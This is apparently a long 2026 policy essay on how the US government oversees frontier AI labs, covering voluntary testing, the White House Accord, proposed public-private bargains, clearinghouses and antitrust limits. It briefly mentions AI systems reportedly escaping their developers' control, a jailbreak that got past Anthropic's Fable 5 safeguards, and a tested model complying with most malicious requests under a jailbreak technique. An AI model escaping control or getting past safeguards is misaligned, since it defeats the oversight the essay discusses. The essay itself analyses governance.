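The order's section on frontier models expressly does not authorize "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing a model. But a later clause preserves the powers agencies already hold under other laws. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used one of those powers to require Anthropic to obtain a licence. A lab can therefore follow the voluntary procedure and still receive a compulsory order from another part of the government.

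Officials had 60 days to design the voluntary AI testing framework. The White House declared it final on 3 August but did not disclose the document, the tests or the date when companies would start using it, according to Wang's *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (2026). The framework was still unpublished in September, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

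Twenty-eight organizations signed Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), which asked Trump to release the White House AI framework. They accepted that the government might need to withhold parts of it, but wanted to know its standards and how it worked. They also warned that sharing the framework only with the largest companies could favour those companies' models over the work of smaller and open-source labs. The signatories included progressive groups and two that usually oppose regulation, Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute.

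### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence addresses what the companies do internally. Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026, after several reports of AI systems escaping their developers' control. The administration had begun using "super intelligence" as its official term for AI that day, so the title doesn't limit the Accord to machines smarter than people.

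The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the text. Each company commits to four layers of control:

- It monitors its models during training and deployment for dangerous abilities in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and ensures that they do not break into other systems.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that someone fixes any problems.
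- An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
- An independent committee of the board of directors receives the reports and oversees the repairs.

Monitoring during training may be the most important commitment, because the June order leaves it to the developer to approach the government. A company that follows the Accord would look for dangerous behaviour in an internal model whether or not it planned to sell the model.

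The text leaves each company wide discretion over how to do this. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it establishes no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. The companies will meet to agree on standards. Each company's reports go to its board, and the four commitments do not require it to send them to the government. They also do not set a level of risk at which a company must stop training.

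Trump described the Accord as morally binding, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). It creates no new legal requirements, and the signatories agree only that "it may make sense" to turn the steps into law as the technology develops. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, compares the Accord with the voluntary commitments that President Biden obtained from AI companies in July and September 2023. It adds that the models have become much more powerful since then, and that many developers already had internal safety teams. The outside audit and the board committee commit a company to more than another promise to have such a team would.

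### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October to coordinate federal policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. Its vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* also lists David Sacks, the former AI czar, and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, as external participants.

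The Force has 120 days to report to the president on the risks of AI, standards for advanced models, civil liberties and the possible harm from too much regulation. If the 120 days run from the announcement, the report is due at the start of February 2027. The Force's reported charter also proposes examining whether the law should require labs to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to get around their safeguards. Such a requirement would be a limited but real step away from the voluntary approach.

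At its first meeting, in mid-October, the Force asked the president's council of science advisers to study three areas, including "model control and accountability," according to RedState's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026). Clayton said the group had also agreed on a way to make sure companies carry out the Accord. As of early November, the administration had not publicly explained how it would do this, according to the Associated Press.

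The Justice Department has formed its own task force, which is the department's main point of contact with Clayton's group. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes the task force's job as coordinating civil and criminal cases that involve AI, with an emphasis on misuse by foreign states, criminals and fraudsters. It will also advise on legislation that promotes innovation "without burdensome regulation." Like the June order, the task force aims criminal law mainly at people who abuse the technology.

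### Why defenders prefer this arrangement

The opening section of the June order attributes American leadership in AI to the industry's talent and to a government that refuses to burden it with rules. The administration has tried to act on this belief since 2025. It scrapped Biden's AI policies and published a plan to remove regulations it considers harmful. In December 2025 Trump signed an order against what the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) calls an "inconsistent and costly compliance regime" arising from different state laws. When the Accord came out, Vice President JD Vance also praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

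Adam Thierer, a policy analyst at the R Street Institute, had made a fuller case years earlier in his book *Permissionless Innovation* (2014). He argues that people should be free to try new technologies by default, and that anyone who wants to stop them should have to show that serious harm is likely. Thierer contrasts this with the precautionary principle, under which the innovator has to prove safety first. He says a society that plans only for the worst case will miss the best outcomes. His main objection to precaution is that its harms are hard to see. People notice a dangerous product, but nobody can point to the medicine or company that never existed because someone could not get a permit.

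His favourite evidence is the commercial internet. In the 1990s Congress protected websites from most liability for what their users posted, and the Clinton administration told agencies to let the private sector lead. The United States then produced most of the world's largest internet companies, while Europe, which chose heavier rules, produced few.

Thierer applied the argument to advanced AI in *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* (2023). He does not deny that AI could be dangerous, but he thinks a global authority with power over computing would be unwise and unworkable, and that countries would not honour a pause while they feared their rivals were still working. He prefers soft law, meaning informal standards, professional norms and agreements that companies and officials can revise quickly. Courts and existing statutes would deal with actual harm.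 The testing agreements and the Accord are close to what he recommends.

Sacks worries more about who would hold the power. In 2025, as AI czar, he said the future to fear was closer to George Orwell's *1984* than to *The Terminator*. He meant a government that uses AI to watch its citizens and control what they read, and AI systems that change their answers to suit the people in office. Close ties between the state and a few companies would make this easier, since officials would need to win over only a handful of executives. If several labs compete and customers can leave, a citizen who distrusts one model can use another.

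In August 2025 Sacks argued that the market was developing in this healthy way. He said the leading models were clustering at similar levels of performance and overtaking one another, whereas pessimists had predicted that one lab would use its model to build ever better ones and leave the others behind. That October he accused Anthropic of using fear to win regulations that would hurt its smaller competitors, a strategy economists call regulatory capture. Anthropic rejected the accusation.

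Defenders also argue that voluntary cooperation can move faster than legislation. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, more than a year and a half before ChatGPT appeared. Lawmakers then had to add provisions for general-purpose models, and the act did not become law until 2024. By contrast, the White House announced a finished testing framework about two months after the June order. As models improve, officials can revise the benchmark without a vote in Congress.

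A lab may also tell a partner things that it would hide from a regulator. If CAISI could fine a company for every flaw it found, the company's lawyers would want to sit in on the tests, and its engineers would have a reason to share as little as possible. OpenAI's quick repair of ChatGPT Agent supports this argument, but it is only one case, and fixing the flaw was plainly in the company's interest. A serious test of voluntary cooperation would be a finding that the company could address only by giving up an important launch.

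Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* counted 40 notable models from American institutions in 2024, compared with 15 from China and three from Europe. Private investment in AI that year was $109 billion in the United States and $9 billion in China. These figures support the claim that private money and competition built the American industry. It is harder to credit light regulation for the American lead, because the United States also had deep capital markets, a large home market, strong universities and an unusual ability to attract foreign researchers. China requires companies to register public chatbots with the government before launch, and Chinese labs still produce some of the world's best open-weight models. Compulsory testing of a few frontier models each year would be a much lighter burden than the general permit system that Thierer criticizes.

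Sacks's argument is stronger on this point because it doesn't depend on what caused the lead. He is warning about power, and competition does disperse power. But the June framework also brings the state and the largest labs closer together. The NSA and a few companies work under a document the public cannot read, and jointly choose who gets early access to the most capable models. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, told the Associated Press that the administration was treating model safety as a national security matter requiring secrecy and executive discretion. Someone who shares Sacks's fear of *1984* should want the framework published, which the administration could do while keeping it entirely voluntary.

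### Promises without legal force

If a company breaks the Accord, no one can fine it for that reason alone. The company could also dismiss a critical auditor and hire a friendlier one. Commercial pressure to break the promise would be greatest when the promise mattered most, because a competitor may launch first if a lab delays a model.

Kupor gave the administration's reply in an October interview. He said companies must test their products and notify the government of problems, and that officials would not simply wait for companies to report that they had done the work. According to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, he suggested outside auditors could report to corporate boards while officials could still verify the results and take enforcement action. He also pointed to existing laws on product liability and corporate responsibility.

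Some of those laws could apply. The FTC can pursue a company that deceives its customers, and a public promise to audit a model might become evidence in such a case. People who suffer harm can sue. But the Accord's requirement of "robust" controls is vague, which makes a breach hard to prove, and courts have not settled how product liability law treats an AI model. Lawsuits also come after the damage, and they deter a company less when the possible loss is larger than it could pay.

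The American nuclear power industry is a better example of self-policing than the ones defenders of voluntary cooperation usually give. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the companies that ran reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Its inspectors, many of them on loan from other plants, visit each site and grade it. The institute tells chief executives how their plants compare with the rest, and the grades affect the companies' insurance premiums. Executives at well-run plants had good reason to press the weaker ones to improve, since another accident anywhere could have shut down the whole industry.

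The political scientist Joseph Rees found in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) that the institute had improved safety substantially, but that it relied on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal agency that can close a plant. When one company ignored years of bad reports, the institute got its way after the commission intervened. The AI companies may similarly fear one another's accidents, but the Accord has no federal agency behind it with a general power to shut down a dangerous model.

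The Commerce Department's June letter partly fills that gap. A lab that gets a "voluntary" request from the White House now has to consider what happened to Anthropic, and this may have helped officials when they asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Defenders can fairly reply that the government isn't helpless, but using this kind of leverage sacrifices much of what they value in the arrangement. Thierer's case for soft law depends on businesses knowing which rules are optional, yet a company can't predict when officials will use an emergency power of doubtful legality, and it has no settled standard to meet beforehand.

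Working together without a statute also exposes the companies to lawsuits. The Accord's signatories have promised to meet regularly to set standards, and competitors who agree among themselves on how to develop a product may break antitrust law. Crowell & Moring notes that plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. Congress could protect safety meetings from such suits, but the president cannot do so through an accord.

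### Models that anyone can download

The June framework works best for a model that stays on its developer's servers. A developer of an open-weight model can go through the same early steps, but cannot recall the weights once they are released. A foreign lab has little reason to take part. If a Chinese company published a model as good at hacking as Mythos Preview, American agencies would get it at the same time as everyone else.

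CAISI can at least test such a model without permission. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of several models from DeepSeek, a Chinese lab. When testers used a common technique for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models tested. The evaluation was useful to companies choosing a model to build on, but it did nothing to stop a criminal from downloading R1-0528.

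Supporters of the voluntary framework have a strong answer to the objection that it does not cover foreign models. Congress cannot bind DeepSeek either, so a compulsory framework would leave the same gap. Kupor made a similar argument against a general slowdown, saying there was "no magical kill switch" to stop adversaries from advancing. On this view, the best protection is to repair American software before the capability spreads, using the clearinghouse and early access for defenders that the June order provides.

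The answer is weaker for American companies, because Congress could require them to test a model before publishing its weights. Defenders would say that such a requirement might push users towards Chinese models and deprive researchers of systems they can study freely. The administration's 2025 AI plan encouraged open-weight models for similar reasons. These are real drawbacks, and they justify testing only the most capable models and keeping the test short, but they do not show that a company should be free to skip it.

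### An evaluator close to the White House

A voluntary system depends on evaluators whom both the labs and the public trust. Repeated leadership changes hurt CAISI in this respect in 2026. Collin Burns became its director in April and lost the job within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. The head of the parent standards institute then became acting director while keeping his main job, and the centre still had no permanent leader in November, according to the Associated Press.

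The centre also stopped publishing its evaluations, and in August members of Congress began asking why. That autumn it was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the White House had recently wanted the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

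None of this proves that anybody has changed a test result, but outsiders would have trouble finding out if someone had. Suppose CAISI concludes that a model is safe enough, and the model's developer is on good terms with the president. If the centre published its methods and results, other researchers could check them. Otherwise, they have to take the conclusion on trust. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) makes this objection to the June order, arguing that people should not have to accept AI's high-stakes outputs on "institutional faith."

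Some people told the Associated Press that the new reporting line, which brings the centre closer to Trump, could give it more prominence and perhaps more money. This is plausible, since an obscure office with $10 million a year has little influence in Washington, and the NSA already has a larger formal role under the June order. OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, which suggests that at least one major lab sees some value in a competent government tester.

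Outside evaluation companies could do part of the work, and OpenAI and Anthropic have promoted them. But the labs can limit what these evaluators see or stop using them. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights group, asked what role government testing would have if companies hired their own evaluators. One possible answer is Kupor's idea of letting auditors do routine checks while officials verify their work, though the government would need enough skilled staff to tell a good audit from a bad one.

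A statutory basis would not by itself protect CAISI from politics. Congress designed the FTC to be independent, but Trump still dismissed its two Democratic commissioners in March 2025. Congress could, however, give the centre a reliable budget and require it to publish at least a summary of each evaluation. Neither measure would force a lab to submit a model, so a defender of voluntary cooperation could support both.

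### The five questions answered

The formal terms leave nearly every decision to the labs, but events in 2026 gave the government more influence than those terms suggest, particularly over releases.

| | Formal terms | Practice in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | The lab pays for its models; the government pays for its own tests | Private investors and customers provide almost all the money; CAISI has $10 million a year |
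| Who owns the model? | The lab | The lab, which usually keeps the weights on servers it owns or rents |
| Who may inspect it? | CAISI, the NSA and outside auditors, each with the lab's consent | CAISI has agreements with five companies and has stopped publishing its results |
| Who may halt a release? | The lab | The lab, though the Commerce Department used export controls to take two Anthropic models offline for over two weeks |
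| Who decides military and intelligence use? | The agency, within the contract terms that the lab accepts | The Pentagon and Anthropic are in dispute over who sets those terms |

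## The case for a negotiated bargain

The testing agreements and the Accord rest mostly on goodwill. The labs let officials see their models but get little in return that they would miss if they ended the arrangements. Supporters of a negotiated bargain think the government has more to offer. It controls permits, visas and counterintelligence, which the labs need, and it needs their models, computing power and engineers. These supporters think the companies should stay private and trade with the government on explicit terms.

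### What each side would give

Buchanan and Collins argue that leaving AI to private companies gave the United States its lead, but that this approach is reaching its limits because money alone cannot remove the next obstacles.

Electricity is their main example. Anthropic has estimated that AI will need 50 gigawatts of new American power by 2028, about as much as Argentina uses. (Buchanan advises Anthropic, as he discloses in the article.) Between 2005 and 2020 the United States added almost no net capacity. China generates more than twice as much electricity and has installed over 90 gigawatts of clean capacity in a single month, though much of that is solar, which runs at full output for only part of the day. American companies can pay for new power plants, and Buchanan and Collins think they should. But a company can't approve a transmission line across several states or shorten an environmental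 review. If it can't build at home, it may go to the Gulf, where a host government could switch off a data centre that the United States relies on.

The government also decides who may work in the country. About 65 percent of leading American AI companies have an immigrant co-founder, and in September 2025 the Trump administration announced a $100,000 fee on the visas that skilled foreign workers most often use. Finally, the government can help the labs guard against foreign spies by warning them of hacking attempts and helping them vet staff.

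In return, the companies would help the armed forces and intelligence agencies use AI. Buchanan and Collins point out that Britain and France invented the tank, but Germany mastered it first. They fear the United States could similarly build the best models but fall behind in using them. Company engineers would also teach officials how reliably models follow instructions, which jobs they can replace and whether they favour attackers or defenders. Without that knowledge, the government would have to make quick decisions about a technology it does not understand.

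The companies' other task is to help keep AI from undermining democracy, but the proposal gives little detail on how. Its most concrete protection is a set of limits on surveillance and other abuses in a security memorandum that President Biden signed in October 2024. Those limits apply to government agencies, and the article does not say what a lab should do if an agency breaks them.

Buchanan and Collins suggest that AI could develop as the American railroads did, with private companies doing most of the building while the government handled permits and set safety rules. The railroads' bargain with the government was harder than this description suggests. The federal government gave them roughly 130 million acres. In exchange, many of them had to carry troops and government freight at reduced rates, an obligation that Congress fully ended only in the 1940s. Congress did not set safety rules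 requiring air brakes and automatic couplers until 1893, when accidents were killing more than two thousand railroad workers a year.

The AI proposal has no equivalent of the reduced rates. It lists what each side should contribute but does not make one contribution conditional on another. Biden set such conditions in January 2025, when he ordered agencies to lease federal land for AI data centres and attach security requirements to the leases. Trump revoked that order in July 2025 and told agencies to speed up permits without asking for access to models in return, which left the government with less to bargain with.

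### Studying what an enemy might build

*Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024), published a year before the grand bargain article, set out in more detail what the government would get from a bargain. Philip Zelikow, who directed the staff of the 9/11 Commission, wrote the essay with a former justice of California's supreme court, a former chief executive of Google and the head of the RAND Corporation.

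They accept that governments should test commercial models, but think such tests cover only part of the danger. Testing a commercial model shows what a customer, or a thief, could do with that product. A hostile state could train a different model on military, police or criminal data, for a purpose that no commercial product would serve. The labs have no commercial reason to study such a model and lack the secret intelligence they would need to study it well.

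The government would therefore have to build up dangerous abilities itself, in secure facilities and with the labs' help. It might take a lab's best model, train it further on classified data and see how much harm it could do. Zelikow and colleagues compare this with vaccine research, in which scientists handle deadly pathogens under strict containment. The work should produce countermeasures and help intelligence agencies recognize the signs that another country is doing the same.

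This proposal carries its own serious risks. The models would be worth stealing, and a rival that learned of the programme could not easily tell whether it was defensive. Biological defence has already run into this problem. In 2001 *The New York Times* revealed that the CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet to study it, and arms control experts disagreed about whether the biological weapons treaty allowed this. Zelikow and colleagues call the work "fraught" and want the government to regulate its safety, but they do not say how the government would reassure other countries.

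They also favour leaving the civilian testing institutes in charge, connected to the security agencies, rather than giving the military the lead, mainly because they want the effort to include allies. American rules on military technology tend to obstruct work with foreigners, including many of the labs' own staff. Those employees would have to believe they were making many countries safer, not just one. The June 2026 order took American policy in the other direction by letting the NSA director decide which models count as "covered".

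Under this plan, the testers would protect a company's secrets and pass relevant findings to the regulators, but they would not regulate. Elected governments would weigh a model's risks against its benefits. This arrangement would preserve the frankness that defenders of voluntary testing value.

Zelikow and colleagues also consider what the companies would give up, since engineers and chips assigned to this work are unavailable for commercial products. They therefore propose long contracts that do not depend on annual budget votes, and faster permits for a few sites that serve the defence mission. Companies might also want clearer rules on copyright and legal liability. If a company receives this support, the government could limit its expansion into neighbouring businesses or make it serve customers on fair terms, as the law once required of railroads.

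The government would enter the negotiation with powers it already has under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the president put government orders for chips or other goods ahead of private ones and demand information from companies. Zelikow and colleagues would keep such powers in reserve, since they think a partnership should not rely heavily on nationalization or "blunt coercion". Companies may still find the offer more attractive if they know the government could use these powers.

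### Ten measures after Mythos

Rosen and Covino wrote their memo for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a Washington think tank, in the weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. It turns the general idea of partnership into ten measures, most of which the executive branch could start without Congress:

1. Protect the models. Agencies would speed up standards for high-security data centres and run a small trial to learn what strong protection costs.
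2. Watch foreign developers. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) would track their chips, staff and models, and link specific warning signs to responses such as tighter export controls.
3. Automate cyber defence. CISA and the NSA would use AI to attack federal networks as a test, and the ODNI would set up an exchange where model and cloud companies could help detect hostile AI agents.
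4. Automate safety research. Labs would promise a share of their computing power for it, and the Department of Energy would buy computing power and negotiate access to models for its own researchers.
5. Create a hub for information on AI risk. The ODNI would combine secret intelligence with CAISI's findings and send the results to the agencies that defend networks.
6. Test internal models. CAISI would negotiate agreements covering models that labs use in-house.
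7. Label AI agents in government. Each agent would have an identifier, so that officials could limit what it may do and shut it off.
8. Improve the tests. The government would fund research on evaluation and accredit outside auditors.
9. Prepare for a crisis. Alongside the reserve of cleared experts, a council would meet when an AI incident passed a set level of severity.
10. Strengthen CAISI. Congress would give it a legal basis as well as the $84 million a year.

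Much of this aims to make the government a competent partner, which any bargain would require. The largest requests to the labs are for computing power, in the fourth measure, and access to internal models, in the sixth. Both are voluntary, and Rosen and Covino do not specify what the labs would get in return for either.

The sixth measure would make the biggest change. Rosen and Covino observe that the existing agreements appear to cover only models that a company plans to release. A test scheduled around the launch can come after the company has used the model internally for months.

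### Clearinghouses

The labs also learn things about one another's models that they may hesitate to share. On 2 June 2026 the Center for AI Safety, the San Francisco nonprofit that organized a well-known 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI, announced a new body in Washington, the Frontier Security Institute. *CAIS Names Former xAI Leader Devin Kim President* (2026) describes the institute as a "translation layer" between AI developers and the national security agencies. The institute's director, Isaac Harris, is a former Navy captain who advised the defence secretary on China.

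*Frontier AI Meets National Security*, a preview of the Frontier Security Institute's website, describes a "clearinghouse". Labs would give their findings to the institute, which would remove the names, combine the findings and put them in a form that officials could use. The June order's clearinghouse handles software flaws, whereas this one would handle what the labs know about AI models. The preview gives three reasons for this. Labs risk antitrust suits if they exchange findings directly, they do not want to be the source of public claims about a competitor, and the government lacks the technical depth to keep up.

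The claim that labs "cannot legally exchange findings" is too strong. Several already share safety information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. The Frontier Security Institute's neutrality is also open to question, because it is working on a framework for testing models with Scale AI, a data company in which Meta bought a 49 percent stake in 2025. The institute replies that it has its own leadership and editorial standards, but a lab would want to know more before handing over a sensitive finding about its model.

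A government body could do the same job with better access to secrets. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) proposes an "AI Threat Fusion Center" within the intelligence community that companies would help govern. It would start with biological and other weapons of mass destruction, where labs and government have no established channel. Agencies could not use a lab's reports to punish it. Hersman, a former Pentagon official, calls the June dispute over Fable 5 a "pickup game" in which both sides made up the rules as they went.

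### A dangerous model that nobody outside has seen

Suppose a lab finishes training a model in January and gives it to its own programmers. In February an employee finds that the model can break into a well-defended corporate network and cover its tracks. The lab had planned to start selling the model in June.

Under the grand bargain, the lab would tell CAISI as part of a closer voluntary relationship, though there is no fixed deadline. CAISI would test the model together with an agency that knows the field, as it did when it worked with the Department of Energy and Anthropic on nuclear weapons knowledge. The lab would pay for the model and the government for its testers. The lab would decide about June. Buchanan and Collins accept that the government would have to consider sweeping regulation if a single user could cause a catastrophe, but they leave that for later.

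Zelikow and colleagues propose that the lab go to a government evaluator that has no power to punish it. The evaluator would test the model with secret data, then assess whether a hostile state could train a more dangerous one. The government would pay the lab for that second stage. The evaluator could not stop the launch, but its report might deter the lab from going ahead. If the evaluator found a catastrophic risk that well outweighed the benefits, anyone harmed later could use the report in court, and the damages might bankrupt the company. This works only if the report is public, because a plaintiff would have great difficulty using a classified one.

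Rosen and Covino would have CAISI test the model in February, with money from Congress and under an agreement covering internal models. The ODNI would compare the result with intelligence on foreign labs, and the crisis council would meet if the finding counted as a severe enough incident. CISA could start warning power companies and hospitals four months before the lab released the model, which it could still do in June.

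If the lab went to the Frontier Security Institute instead, officials would receive the finding without the lab's name, but anonymity is hard to keep when only two or three companies could have built such a model. The institute has no power over a release either, and its published plans do not say who would pay for urgent work on one lab's model.

So all four designs leave the launch decision to the lab. They differ mainly in how soon the government finds out, and four months of warning could greatly help the people who have to repair the software.

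### The deal that ended the June shutdown

None of these plans describes the way officials learned about Fable 5's weakness in June 2026. Researchers at Amazon, an Anthropic partner, found a way past the model's safeguards, and the government became aware of their report. The Commerce Department then issued its directive. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that on 26 June Commerce exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The remaining controls ended four days later.

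The settlement is the closest thing so far to the bargain these writers want. According to Sobhan, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that he was lifting the controls because Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on procedures for current and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick added that he could reimpose the controls if the company broke its word.

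Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the company's side of the bargain. When a model advances the frontier in an area that matters to national security, Anthropic says it will give designated agencies access to the model and its safeguards before broad release. It also says it will assign staff to work alongside the government's testers, provide "a significant compute allocation" for government testing and research, and promptly tell officials about serious ways around its safeguards.

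Anthropic had trained a new filter that it said blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also refused harmless requests more often. To support its earlier claim that the technique revealed little, it reported that every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could reproduce the one attack demonstration in Amazon's report. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that both the old and new safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

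The two sides had no agreed measure of how serious a "jailbreak" (a way around the safeguards) had to be before the government should step in. Anthropic, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, has proposed scoring each jailbreak on four things: how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attacker needs, and how easily someone could find it. Amazon's technique would presumably score low on the first. A scale like this would help any future bargain, provided someone other than the companies can check the scores.

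The terms still don't cover the model in the February example. They provide for access before a broad release, which might come long after the lab's own staff start using a model. The government also had its strongest bargaining position only because it had already taken the product off the market.

### Who would capture whom?

In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that industries tend to acquire the regulation that governs them and shape it for their own benefit. The railroads are again an early example. In 1892 Richard Olney, a railroad lawyer who became attorney general the next year, advised a client against trying to abolish the new Interstate Commerce Commission, because its supervision was "almost entirely nominal" and satisfied the public's demand for control.

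A bargain with the labs would give them several ways to influence the officials they negotiate with. The government would learn much of what it knows about AI from company engineers. Testers would depend on the companies for computing time, as they will under Anthropic's June terms. CAISI is too small to refuse such help comfortably, even if its budget is $15 million, the higher figure, which comes from Third Way's *Check Before Launch*.

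Many of the people proposing partnerships also have ties to the industry. Besides Buchanan's advisory work, Eric Schmidt, one of Zelikow's co-authors, was an early investor in Anthropic. The Atlantic Council's *US leadership in the age of AI* (2026), which calls for "a new model of public and private partnership", came from a commission that included employees of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. The think tank's own staff and contributors wrote the report, and it says donors do not control the content. As a result of these ties, smaller developers, consumer groups and the states had less say in drafting the terms, though the ties do not make the arguments wrong.

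Supporters can reply that the government already depends on the labs, and that a written bargain would at least let outsiders see what each side gets. A stronger CAISI could check a company's claims instead of repeating them. Separating testers from regulators also helps, because an engineer who has spent months working with a lab would not decide its case. These protections depend on Congress funding them and on both sides publishing what they agree to. The public learned of the June settlement from a company blog post and a cabinet secretary's letter, which included no schedule or budget.

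### Favours for the largest labs

Even an honest negotiator could end up protecting the companies already taking part in the negotiations. Permits, government contracts and early notice of a secret testing threshold all give a lab an advantage over labs without them.

The government's reliance on AT&T helped the company avoid a breakup. In 1949 the Justice Department sued to separate the telephone monopoly from its manufacturing arm, Western Electric. The Defense Department, which relied on the company for missile and radar work, pressed to keep the two together. The 1956 settlement let AT&T keep Western Electric, and its telephone monopoly lasted until the 1980s. But AT&T had to license its existing patents, including those on the transistor, mostly without charge, and stay out of most other businesses. These terms gave the public something substantial, though it might have got more if the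 Defense Department had been more reluctant to support AT&T.

Zelikow and colleagues anticipate the problem by proposing limits on expansion and a duty to serve customers fairly. Published rules for entry would help too. Fellows at the Federation of American Scientists are working on independent assessment and open criteria for the "trusted partners" who get early access under the June order, according to *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026).

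The labs have their own terms in mind. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) builds on state laws in California, New York and Illinois. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) explains that the plan would write those laws into a federal framework, strengthen CAISI and then stop the states from setting their own rules. That is a real trade, but the states would give up power in a deal between the federal government and the industry.

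### What competitors may tell each other

American antitrust law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn price-fixing outright and judge most other cooperation by its effects. Customers probably benefit if two labs share information about a jailbreak that works on both their models. But an agreement to delay their next models by six months would restrict what customers can buy, and it may be illegal even if the labs' motive is good.

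Company lawyers worry about the first case as well as the second. The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration in late 2024 and did not replace them. Just Security reports that employees of leading developers often cite their lawyers' antitrust concerns as a central reason for not cooperating more. In April 2026, the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division said he wanted America to be an AI "giant" but did not want companies "running afoul" of the rules on sharing information, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026).

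The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), which usually opposes regulation, asked the two agencies for a safe harbour, meaning a published promise not to challenge certain kinds of cooperation on AI safety and cybersecurity. In its *Response to the FTC and the DOJ's Request for Comment* (2026), the venture capital firm a16z argues that the present uncertainty hurts startups most, because large companies can afford to have lawyers examine each project. It wants any safe harbour to depend on the companies' market power as well as on what they do together. This would make it harder for the biggest labs to use safety meetings against smaller rivals, but those labs also have the most dangerous findings to share.

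*How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) argues that policymakers already have the tools to fix the problem. One is the Defense Production Act, which lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements among competitors and gives the participants a defence against antitrust suits. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power in 2020 to let medical suppliers coordinate during the pandemic. Hersman adds that a central body could combine anonymous data so that the companies never exchange it directly.

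Antitrust is therefore a manageable objection to sharing technical findings, but a much more serious one to a joint slowdown. According to Lawfare, Anthropic has said it would expect to slow or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. A private agreement to do that would invite a lawsuit. Companies would face less legal risk if the government set the limit.

### Keeping both sides to the deal

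A lab can leave a voluntary bargain when it becomes expensive. Third Way, a centrist think tank, criticizes the current testing mainly for this reason and wants mandatory vetting instead. The government can break its word just as easily. A data centre takes years to build and decades to pay for, but a new president can cancel an order on permits or visas, as Trump did with Biden's leases.

Contracts would help with the routine parts. They can set when testers get a model, how many computing hours they may use and what the government pays, and a court can award damages if either side defaults. Contracts are less effective at stopping a launch, since a company may decide that being first to market is worth more than the penalty.

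That leaves the threat to bring back export controls, which clearly mattered to Anthropic. But Mayer Brown reports that a customer with employees in Canada has sued to overturn the directive, arguing in part that Commerce exceeded its authority. If a court agreed, the government would lose much of its leverage over the June terms. Mayer Brown suggests Commerce could instead publish a temporary control that states the technical thresholds, so every developer would know them in advance. This would be fairer to the other labs, though it would not settle whether online access to a model counts as an export.

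Buchanan and Collins expect "constant renegotiation" because the technology keeps changing. Renegotiation makes sense for power supplies or testing methods, but not for a decision about a dangerous release. Anthropic says the rules should eventually become "strong regulation" that applies equally to all frontier developers. A bargain could still supply things like engineers, computing power and electricity, which a statute alone would not, and Congress could put the power to stop a release in a separate law.

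### The five questions under a bargain

The proposals agree on ownership and leave most of the power over releases where it is now.

| | The proposed bargains | Anthropic's June 2026 settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | The lab pays for its commercial models; the government pays for tests and for defence work it orders | Anthropic provides staff and computing power for government tests |
| Who owns the model? | The lab | Anthropic |
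| Who may inspect it? | CAISI or another evaluator, by agreement; one proposal extends this to internal models | Designated agencies, before the broad release of a model that advances the frontier in security-related areas |
| Who may halt a release? | The lab, under pressure from public findings, lawsuits or reserve powers | Anthropic, though Commerce says it can reimpose controls |
| Who decides military and intelligence use? | The government, with the labs' technical help and within limits it sets for itself | The published terms do not settle this |

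## The case for binding control of private labs

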